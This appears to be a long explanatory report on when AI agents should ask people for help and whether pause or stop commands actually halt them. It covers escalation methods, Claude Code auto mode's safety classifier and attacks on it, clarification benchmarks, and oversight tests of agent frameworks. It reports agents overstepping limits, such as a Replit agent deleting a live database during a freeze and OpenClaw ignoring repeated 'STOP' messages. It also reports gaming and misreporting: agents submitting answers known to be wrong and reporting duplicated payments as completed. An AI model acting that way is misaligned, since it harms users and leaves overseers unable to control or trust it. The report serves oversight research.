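4. For a new invoice, it lists every supplier to which the agent gives at least 20%.

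If the agent gives one Meridian a 70% probability of being the right supplier and the other 30%, both are on the list and it asks. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, only one remains on the list, and the agent pays it. With a small correction for the number of past invoices, the list will contain the right supplier at least 95% of the time. Lin and colleagues describe KnowNo, a system for robots that similarly asks for help when too many plans remain plausible.

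The guarantee requires old and new cases to be "exchangeable", meaning that every order is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled them together. Buying a competitor with unfamiliar suppliers would break this assumption. An agent's own actions can break it too, because each step changes the situations that follow. The guarantee also weakens over a long task. If each of ten steps has a 5% error allowance, then without further assumptions the chance of at least one error is only guaranteed to be no more than 50%.

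Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average. The list could contain the right supplier for all 800 routine invoices but only 150 of the 200 ambiguous ones. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) presents a conformal method for deciding when a group of models should escalate to a person, and warns that the method doesn't guarantee safety for individual cases or subgroups.

### Trying a stronger model first

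A stronger model is usually much cheaper to consult than a person. If each consultation costs €0.50 and an error costs €2,000, the stronger model only has to be right 0.025 percentage points more often than the first model to cover its cost.

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, built such a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They recorded a weaker model's internal states on practice tasks and noted which ones led to success or failure. On a new task, the system calculates

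u = (distance to past successes)² − (distance to past failures)²

A high u means the current state looks more like the failures. The system checks u at the start and after every action, and hands the task to Claude Opus 5 if u exceeds a threshold. The weaker model then becomes an observer. Every three steps, it works out what it would do next, and if its own u is high, the system discards Opus's pending action and has Opus reconsider with more reasoning.

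With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the weaker model, LEASH completed 73.7% of tasks. Qwen alone completed 37.4%, and Opus alone completed 72.9%. LEASH cost $0.41 per task, 19% less than Opus. Handing over the same share of tasks at random lowered the completion rate to 61.7%.

These gains came from a fairly weak signal. Its AUROC was only 0.61 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, for the two other models on which the researchers compared ways of predicting failure during a task. An unnecessary handover wastes little when the stronger model is cheap, so the system can tolerate many false alarms, more than a clerk taking the handovers would.

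The observer's contribution is uncertain. The published percentages imply that adding it produced 15 more successes, but only five were on tasks where it intervened. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated its effect. They also note that their score estimates whether the weaker agent will fail, not whether the stronger one will succeed. On the Meridian invoice, both models would have the same two records and no tax number. Unless the stronger model finds new evidence, the agent should still ask a person.

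### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code uses a separate classifier in its auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, covered the launch in March, and it has since become the default for interactive sessions. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, most actions go through the following steps:

1. The user's rules can allow the action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
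2. If no rule applies, Claude Code generally allows actions that only read data and edits to files in the working directory.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and can try another way.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and left out the results of tool calls because a file or web page may contain malicious instructions.

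A quick yes-or-no check comes first, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the same information before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, this second look reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

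By default, auto mode's classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, releases to live systems, and sending sensitive data to outsiders. It should also block some actions based on guesses. In an example based on Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name. The classifier would block this because the user hadn't identified the job, which might have belonged to someone else.

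After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the pending action, auto mode resumes. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average. If a session reaches the limit much sooner, the agent probably keeps overreaching or the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. An agent never reaches the limit if the classifier allows all its wrong guesses.

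Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or saved instructions call for them. Discouraging questions could be costly. In the Meridian example, it puts €480 at risk, while removing the approval prompt gives up €62 of value.

### Can a classifier replace the prompts?

The main evidence for replacing prompts is the trial in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the testers. A classifier can also review actions that would never justify interrupting a person, because each check takes so few resources. Anthropic also commissioned attacks from outside companies. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of Apollo Research's synthetic attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with malicious text succeeded in auto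 mode.

Willison wants more independent confirmation of the results on attacks. One worry is that a software package's instructions could tell the agent to run a second package, which then steals data. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. This reduces L in the rule, so less depends on anyone catching the error.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, though it calls the mode a substantial improvement for those who had switched off all checks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

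The Meridian payment looks neither dangerous nor unauthorised, and the evidence of a second supplier is in a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive.

Yang and colleagues also had nine models check the recorded actions with and without the results of earlier tool calls. The tool results helped only when the request stated what the user allowed, in which case they cut the share of out-of-scope actions the checks missed from 9% to 2%. With the original requests, the checks missed 58% without tool results and 62% with them.

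Tool results mattered most when a command identified its target only by number. Even when the limits were stated, the checks missed 60% of wrongly cancelled jobs without the tool results and 4% with them. The same problem arises when a payment identifies the supplier only by number.

Using a stronger model did not fix Claude Code's check. When the researchers tried one, the check missed one of 24 bad actions instead of ten, but only because the model refused to complete the second stage, which the software treats as a block. Blocks on legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

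Stating the limits before the agent started worked better than any of these checks. In 384 new runs with the limits in the request, none of the three agents proposed an action outside them. But the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real user would have to supply them, perhaps in answer to a question.

For the invoice, the company could add a rule that holds any payment when the supplier search returns more than one match. Claude Code also lets an application attach a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read, such as "two suppliers match this name". Neither approach depends on the agent reporting its own doubt, but both work only if the search finds the second Meridian.

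## Do current agents ask at the right moments?

An agent's log contains only the questions it asked. To measure missed questions, researchers remove some of the information from tasks that agents can already solve and count how often the agents ask for it.

### Tasks with hidden gaps

HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues released in April 2026, contains 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. Annotators put three to five information gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. Of these gaps, 42% are missing values, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be; 36% are ambiguous terms, such as "countries in the Middle East"; and 22% are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones. The agent can't find the answers in its files, and the researchers kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking.

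Agents can detect most gaps only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had full access, but 11% when it could read the tasks and ask questions without opening the databases. Similarly, the Meridian agent can't detect that there are two suppliers until it searches the supplier list.

The agent asks through a tool that plays a knowledgeable colleague. Behind the tool, a language model compares each question with the list of gaps. A question that targets a gap gets the exact answer, and any other question gets the reply "irrelevant question". The score combines two measures:

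- precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions
- recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, of which four are relevant and resolve one gap each. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is therefore 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas a simple average would be 44%. Ask-F1 is low if either measure is low, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

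However, Ask-F1 does not measure how much filling a gap is worth. An agent that asked one relevant question and stopped would have 100% precision, 20% recall and an Ask-F1 of 33%. With the previous section's figures for the Meridian invoice (a gain of €500 per useful answer and a cost of €20 per question), the agent that asked 50 questions would save the company €1,000 and the agent that asked one would save €480, but Ask-F1 ranks the second agent higher. Ask-F1 may still be the better guide in an office, since few clerks would put up with 50 questions.

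### How the models did in April

The table shows the database tasks. Success means that at least one of three attempts passed.

| Model | Success with all information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
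| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

On the programming tasks, Opus 4.6 fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, and none of the four models found more than 37% of the gaps.

The falls are so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass, so it could ask most of the right questions and still fail most of the tasks. A database task has four gaps on average. If Opus 4.6 finds each one 61% of the time, independently, it would find all four in 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to its actual 39.3%. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4, so its misses must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

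The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per database task and usually continued with a wrong assumption. Gemini asked 6.6 per task, many of them too broad. Opus 4.6 sometimes detected the problem but didn't act on it. In 8 of the 20 failures that the researchers attributed to pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, although it could have asked a question.

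Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Precision, recall and task success all rose on tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about noticing gaps. Even without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The model can therefore ask almost three irrelevant or repeated questions for each relevant one and still gain points, so a company whose clerks are busy might want a larger penalty.

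### Newer models and newer tests

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Muse Wonder 1.0 now leads Scale Labs' HiL-Bench leaderboard with 79.67, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. If these scores are success rates, as on the paper's own leaderboard, the best model now does about as well when it has to ask for missing information as April's models did when they were given all of it (75% to 89%). Two thirds of the tasks are public, so some of the improvement may come from models having seen them.

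Two other benchmarks from 2026 are less encouraging. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and created six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or a constraint was vague or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in total. A run counted as a success if the agent finished the task and obeyed all the original rules, including any that the incomplete version left out.

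| What was incomplete | Finished | Obeyed the rules | Success | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
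| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask usually counted as not finishing. The last column corrects for this by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This generously assumes that the answer would have supplied everything missing.

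Agents did worst when a task left out a constraint. They finished these tasks as often as the complete ones but broke the unstated rule nearly every time. The small estimated gain implies that they asked in only about one run in 20, compared with roughly a third of the runs with a missing goal. An agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but it can carry on without knowing about a rule, just as the Meridian agent could pay an invoice without knowing that the company requires a delivery note first. In an office, breaking a rule would do the same damage whether or not anyone had mentioned it to the agent, though it is harsh to fail the agent for breaking one that nobody mentioned.

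How often agents asked questions also depended more on the harness than on the model. On average, agents asked a question in 26.6% of incomplete runs with the NullClaw harness, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. A language model played 44 different people, such as a retired traveller or a student on a tight budget, who put each request in their own words and often left things out. Average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the reworded ones.

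Half of the tasks involved finding information, and the users' omissions were concentrated in these tasks. On them, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of runs. Even GPT-6 Astra seems to have asked largely regardless of whether anything was missing, since it also asked in 21.1% of runs with the original, complete instructions. Across all nine models, 24% of the 609 questions concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said. Only 15% of GPT-6 Astra's questions were useful.

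The researchers then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, but this didn't help it complete more of the users' requests. The completion rate went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Better questions would have fixed only part of the problem. In 60% of the cases where a reworded request lowered the score, the agent had worked on everything the user mentioned but got some of it wrong. In 17%, the agent lost points only on things the user never said. In another 11%, the user had asked to see a draft first, the agent correctly stopped, and the benchmark counted this as a failure.

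### When an answer loses its value

An agent can also ask a good question too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures the effect of delay without letting the agent decide when to ask. The researchers gave agents incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. They compared the results with runs in which the agent had the information from the start or never received it. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Input" means which file or data source to use.

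| Missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, programming | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, programming | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

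In the short tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 70% did not help. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually.

The paper explains the decline with a simple limit. Let V(0) be the value of an answer at the start, and C(t) the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. The value at time t is then

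V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

If 60% of an agent's actions so far depended on a guess about the goal and nobody can undo them, an answer about the goal keeps at most 40% of its original value. Programmers can rewrite code, which may be why late answers remained useful in the programming tasks. Even at the 90% point, learning the goal raised success from 46% to 71%.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. The programming results contradict this, and the evidence from the short tasks is thin because each row of the table is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model.

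In a separate test, three models ran 100 sessions each and decided for themselves when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are now out of date. The two that asked did so late, but the test doesn't show how much this hurt their results, because it used long office tasks in which even an early answer about the goal had made no measurable difference.

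An agent can settle the goal first and ask about particular records as it finds them. It can't ask everything at the beginning, because many gaps only become visible after it has done some work.

### Vague and compound questions

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the wording of questions. They deleted details from existing tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, told the agents that critical information might be missing, and had a language model that knew the original instructions play the user. On incomplete versions of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had always solved with full instructions, its success rate was 47% without questions and 78% with them. The simulated user could have supplied everything missing, so much of the remaining failure came from what the agent asked or how it used the answers.

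A second language model looked for flaws in the questions. "What file?" is vague because it doesn't tell the user what the options are. "Should I use the April or the May attendance file?" does, and the user can answer it in a word. A compound question combines several questions, and the user may answer only one. If the Meridian agent asks "Can you confirm the supplier, the due date and the cost centre?", a clerk might reply "Yes, due Friday", and the agent could take that as confirmation of the supplier.

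Compound questions were the most common flaw. But problems with wording were only slightly more common in failed runs, averaging about 71% across the five models, compared with 67% overall. Asking about the wrong thing rose more, from 41% overall to 58% in failed runs, and asking too little rose from 26% to 48%. Wording probably matters less than whether the agent has noticed what it needs to ask about.

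The benchmarks also treat these questions differently. HiL-Bench rejects very broad questions and matches a compound question to at most one gap, so an agent that asks about two gaps at once gets at most one answer. In part of LHAW, the simulated user answers as much of the question as it can. A patient colleague would probably do the same, so HiL-Bench may exaggerate the harm.

A vague detail in the user's request can be worse than an obvious omission. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the detail made some agents notice it was missing. "Pay Meridian" is vague in the same way, since it appears to name the supplier.

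Agents respond to what they are told about the user's time. When the instructions described a user who was waiting to answer, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they described a very busy user, it asked 124 questions and the score rose by 16.7 points. The average gain was therefore about 0.13 points per question for the first 124 questions and about 0.06 for the other 142, so the agent had some sense of which questions mattered most.

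### Why frequent questions can still miss the gaps

Data from everyday use seem to show a different pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary from CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers. The comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions, according to figure captions reprinted by MarketNews. The study also found that experienced users, whose habits were mentioned earlier, let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupted it more often.

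The study compares how often agents ask questions with how often people interrupt them, while the benchmarks measure how well the questions match the gaps in the tasks. Suppose 1,000 complex tasks contain 300 gaps. The agent asks 200 questions, of which 48 (24%, the same share as in PersonaCUABench) are about a gap, and people interrupt 90 times. The agent asks more than twice as often as people interrupt, but it raises only 16% of the gaps and its Ask-F1 is 19%.

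People also can't interrupt an agent over an unstated guess they don't notice, so a low interruption count is as ambiguous as a low rejection rate.

The reasons for stopping fit this explanation. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* reports from the same study that 35% of Claude Code's stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and only 13% were to clarify a vague request. A programmer may welcome a question about which of two designs to use, but that question won't reveal a missing rule. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). In at least some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked for that context before going ahead.

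HiL-Bench is also harder than ordinary work because it excludes gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default. Everyday requests have many such gaps, so an agent that guesses sensibly will often be right there but nearly always wrong on HiL-Bench. Anthropic's study predates auto mode, which discourages questions, so Claude Code may now ask less often.

### What simulated users can't show

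In HiL-Bench the simulated colleague is always available, never gets annoyed and almost always gives the right answer. Real people are less reliable, so even a well-chosen question can get a wrong answer. Suppose an agent finds all four gaps in a task and asks one clear question about each, for a perfect Ask-F1. If the person answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently, all four answers are right in 81% of tasks. If the person is right 80% of the time, that falls to 41%.

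PersonaCUABench gives some idea of how users' wrong answers affect an agent, although it wasn't designed to test this. Simulated users added details that weren't in the task in 78% of their answers, and 9% of answers contradicted it. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. When the agent had the original instructions, it didn't ask and it completed the task.

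Invented answers also make it harder to interpret the experiment that forced GPT-6 Astra to ask. On tasks that required an action and came with complete instructions, its success rate fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. In the five tasks it failed only when forced to ask, the simulated user had added a condition, such as wanting to confirm by message before hiring someone, and the agent followed it. Following the condition might have been right with a real user.

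Simulated users are also wordier and more polite than real users, and their first messages are more complete, according to a comparison with 451 real people that Li and colleagues cite. Real requests may therefore omit more information than the requests in these benchmarks.

The scores also show little about how an agent handles a doubtful answer. A clerk might say "Leeds" from memory when the agent has already seen a delivery note from the Meridian in Cork. The agent should mention the note and ask again. If the clerk doesn't know, the agent should ask the purchasing manager. HiL-Bench can't test either situation, because its simulated colleague never misremembers or says "I don't know".

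## Does a pause or stop command halt the agent's actions?

A pause or stop command does not always halt the agent's actions. It may be only a message asking the model to stop, which the model can lose or ignore. A command that makes the harness block further tool calls is stronger, but in several widely used agent frameworks (ready-made software for building a harness), some actions still go through during a pause or after a cancellation.

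### Telling the model to stop

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software platform Replit when it deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune (2025). The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases. Unlike a typed instruction to freeze, this separation protects the live data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

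In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked the personal agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. By her account, which Willison republished, the agent started a mass deletion. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she sent it three messages, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer hosting it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails.

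According to Yue, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older conversation with a summary to stay within the model's context limit. The summary left out her instruction. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, which never triggered compaction. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) recommends that harnesses reload standing rules from their source after every summary and keep the user's messages word for word, up to a size limit.

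That would not explain why the later messages failed. They may have reached the model too late, since some harnesses hold a message sent mid-turn until the turn ends.

Even a timely message works only if the model acts on it. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through. The instructions included the rule for when an action was authorised. When the models received timely notice, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead with the unauthorised actions, even when they could have looked up the change.

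A model that obeys a stop command immediately still can't take back a command that is already running. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment that sends an agent a halt message during a server check and counts the agent as stopped if it issues no further commands. An agent could therefore count as stopped while its last command continued to delete files.

### What people expect a stop to do

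Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out four conditions that a person would reasonably expect the harness to meet:

- While the agent waits for approval, none of the actions that the approval is meant to control take effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- Resuming the work doesn't repeat an action.
- Once the harness has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more takes effect.

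An action takes effect once the tool can no longer reverse it, for example when the tool hands an email over for delivery. The agent may keep reading and calculating during a pause without breaking any of these conditions.

The frameworks don't formally guarantee all of these conditions, which Khan infers from the controls' names and documentation. For example, LangGraph describes its approval feature as pausing "graph execution", which suggests that it pauses the whole workflow rather than one branch.

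Each condition can fail in an ordinary accounts department:

| Failure | What happens first | What happens next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parallel action runs during the pause | The agent requests the Meridian payment and an email announcing it. The harness holds the payment. | The email goes out while the clerk is deciding. | The clerk rejects the payment, but Meridian expects the money. |
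| An action repeats on resume | One step of the workflow pays the invoice, then asks whether to archive it. | The clerk says yes, and the framework reruns the step from its beginning. | Meridian receives €96,000. |
| A tool finishes after cancellation | The payment tool is running when the clerk presses Stop. The screen shows "cancelled". | The tool keeps running in the background and sends the payment. | The clerk believes that no money moved. |
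| An action lands after its deadline | The tool has 30 seconds. At 30 seconds the harness reports a timeout. | At 34 seconds the bank accepts the payment. | If the clerk has started again by hand, the company pays twice. |

Many agent frameworks run independent calls at the same time, and a request for approval pauses only the branch that made it. An email in another branch can therefore go out while a clerk is still reviewing the request. If the clerk then says no and means that to cover the email too, the email may already have been sent. Some frameworks also save their progress only between steps, so they restart an interrupted step from the beginning and can repeat actions it had already completed.

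### Six frameworks tested

Khan tested these failures with small programs that used no language model, so any failure came from the framework. Each program contained one control, such as an approval, and an action that wrote a line to a log. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, then checked when and how often the line appeared.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during a pause | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a reported timeout |
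|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but the report comes late |

All five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action let a parallel action run during the pause. CrewAI has no such pause because it only collects feedback after a tool has run. When an action passes its deadline, CrewAI keeps the caller waiting and reports the timeout only after the action has taken effect.

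Differences between frameworks show that some of these failures are avoidable. Three frameworks record completed work, so they don't repeat it. The OpenAI toolkit doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it couldn't interrupt. Cancellation often depends on how the tool runs, which the clerk can't see. In three of the Python frameworks, a tool written to accept interruptions stopped cleanly, while the same tool on a separate thread ran to the end.

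Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out when parallel actions run during an approval pause. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. A developer with a fixed workflow can therefore avoid this failure in LangGraph by never putting an action with side effects in the same step as an approval. This is harder when the model decides which calls to make together.

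These were mid-2026 releases, but newer versions still offer only limited guarantees. *Airlock* (2026) lists the controls in several of them. Cancelling a LangGraph run stops the process doing the work, though a tool call may already have started. CrewAI has no stop command. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

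Developers who write their own harness can make the same mistakes. Joshi built a harness and pressed Ctrl-C, the usual way to interrupt a program, while it was running a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running and completed its side effect.

### How often it happens with real models

A parallel action can only escape if the agent requests it together with the one that needs approval. Khan measured this with four models and three tasks that had tended to produce such requests in earlier tests. Each model ran 300 times in a real LangGraph workflow. A consequential action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs:

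| Model | Runs in which an action escaped |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 (9%) |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model requested the consequential action alongside another call, the action ran without approval. This is largely because Khan's workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on the branch beside it. The percentages therefore mainly measure how often each model bundled its requests on tasks chosen to encourage bundling. Newer models may behave differently.

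On ordinary tasks the problem hardly appeared. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude called tools on τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark. The models often looked up several things at once but usually made changes one at a time. In the 71 turns that included a change, neither model combined a change with a harmless lookup. Claude never requested two changes together, while GPT-4o did so in 9 of its 52 turns with changes. Khan calls the gap "latent" because the models' usual behavior hides it but the framework does not prevent it.

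Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. "Pay Meridian and let them know" is a job of this kind. Tasks with several changes are also common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions require at least two changes in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

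Khan found 13 public bug reports that directly described failures of these controls, including work that started over when resumed and work that kept running after it was cancelled. None described an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Such actions may be rare, or people may not notice them.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small separate program that every side effect has to pass through. Before a tool sends an email or a payment, it submits the action to the gate with the run's name and a unique identifier, such as "pay invoice 4471". The gate then checks, in this order:

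1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the repeat.
3. If someone has rejected this action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action, and the tool carries it out.

The framework can still run branches in parallel or leave a cancelled tool running, but the tool can't act without a release. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate, no tool acted without a release. The gate only holds actions that the company has marked as needing approval. If the company marks the Meridian payment but not the email announcing it, the email can be sent without approval.

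The gate can't detect a repeat if the agent generates a new identifier for each attempt. If two different payments share an identifier, the gate blocks the second, which at least makes the mistake visible. The gate can save its decisions to disk before confirming them, so that it still blocks repeats after a crash.

This works only if tools cannot bypass the gate. If developers forget to connect a tool to it, that tool can still act during a pause. Khan showed how the operating system can block a tool's network access to everything except the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Tools that act through shared files need separate restrictions.

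Controlling the credentials offers similar protection. In the design described in *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), only the component that checks approvals holds the login for the final action. An agent without the bank login can't pay Meridian, whatever it tries. The paper notes that coding agents usually run commands where they can reach the user's own credentials, so they could bypass such a check.

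Khan formally verified a model of the gate's decision rules, using mathematical proof and exhaustive computer checking. In this model, the gate never releases an action twice, and it never releases a rejected action or any action from a cancelled run. The proofs don't cover the deployed program directly, so Khan ran the program and the model through 12 million random operations and found no disagreement between them. The checking also exposed a bug in an earlier version, where a late rejection could make the record show an action as rejected after the gate had already released it.

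The gate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench retail tasks with automatic approval, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change and released all 20 legitimate changes. The tasks took about 37 seconds with or without it. In a separate test, saving each decision to disk raised the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds, still far less than the time a clerk needs to read the request.

### When the bank's reply never arrives

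A gate cannot recall a payment after releasing it. If the bank's reply is then lost, blocking every retry prevents a double payment but could leave the invoice unpaid.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking the bank's records doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the payment request times out. It may never have reached the bank, or it may be stuck in a queue and go through in ten minutes. Until then, the records look identical in both cases, so an agent that would pay again within those ten minutes in the first case will also do so in the second, and pay twice. Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

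Li measured how often nine recent models repeated an action in a simulated set of services. The strongest models, when instructed to do everything exactly once, repeated an action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. In 90% of all runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique identifier sent with the request, which the receiving service accepts only once. The harness can then send the Meridian payment again with the same key, and the bank will pay at most once. Offering keys for every action cut the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. The harness can prevent this by attaching the keys itself.

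### What an approval has to cover

If a system identifies a payment only as "pay invoice 4471", the agent could change the payee after the clerk approves the payment. The approval therefore has to cover the exact action, including the payee, account and amount. The enterprise design described earlier does this by having the harness run exactly the call it saved.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the code a customer uses to authorise an online payment in Europe is tied to the amount and the payee, and that changing either makes the code invalid. Agent software is often less strict. In four of the eight agent systems where the researchers could measure this, the action could change after approval.

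An approval can also go out of date even if the action stays the same. Say the clerk approves a payment to supplier record 1182 on Monday, and on Tuesday someone changes the bank account in that record. The payment call still refers to record 1182, but the money would go to an account the clerk never saw. The harness should recheck the facts the approval relied on at the moment of payment and ask for a new decision if they have changed.

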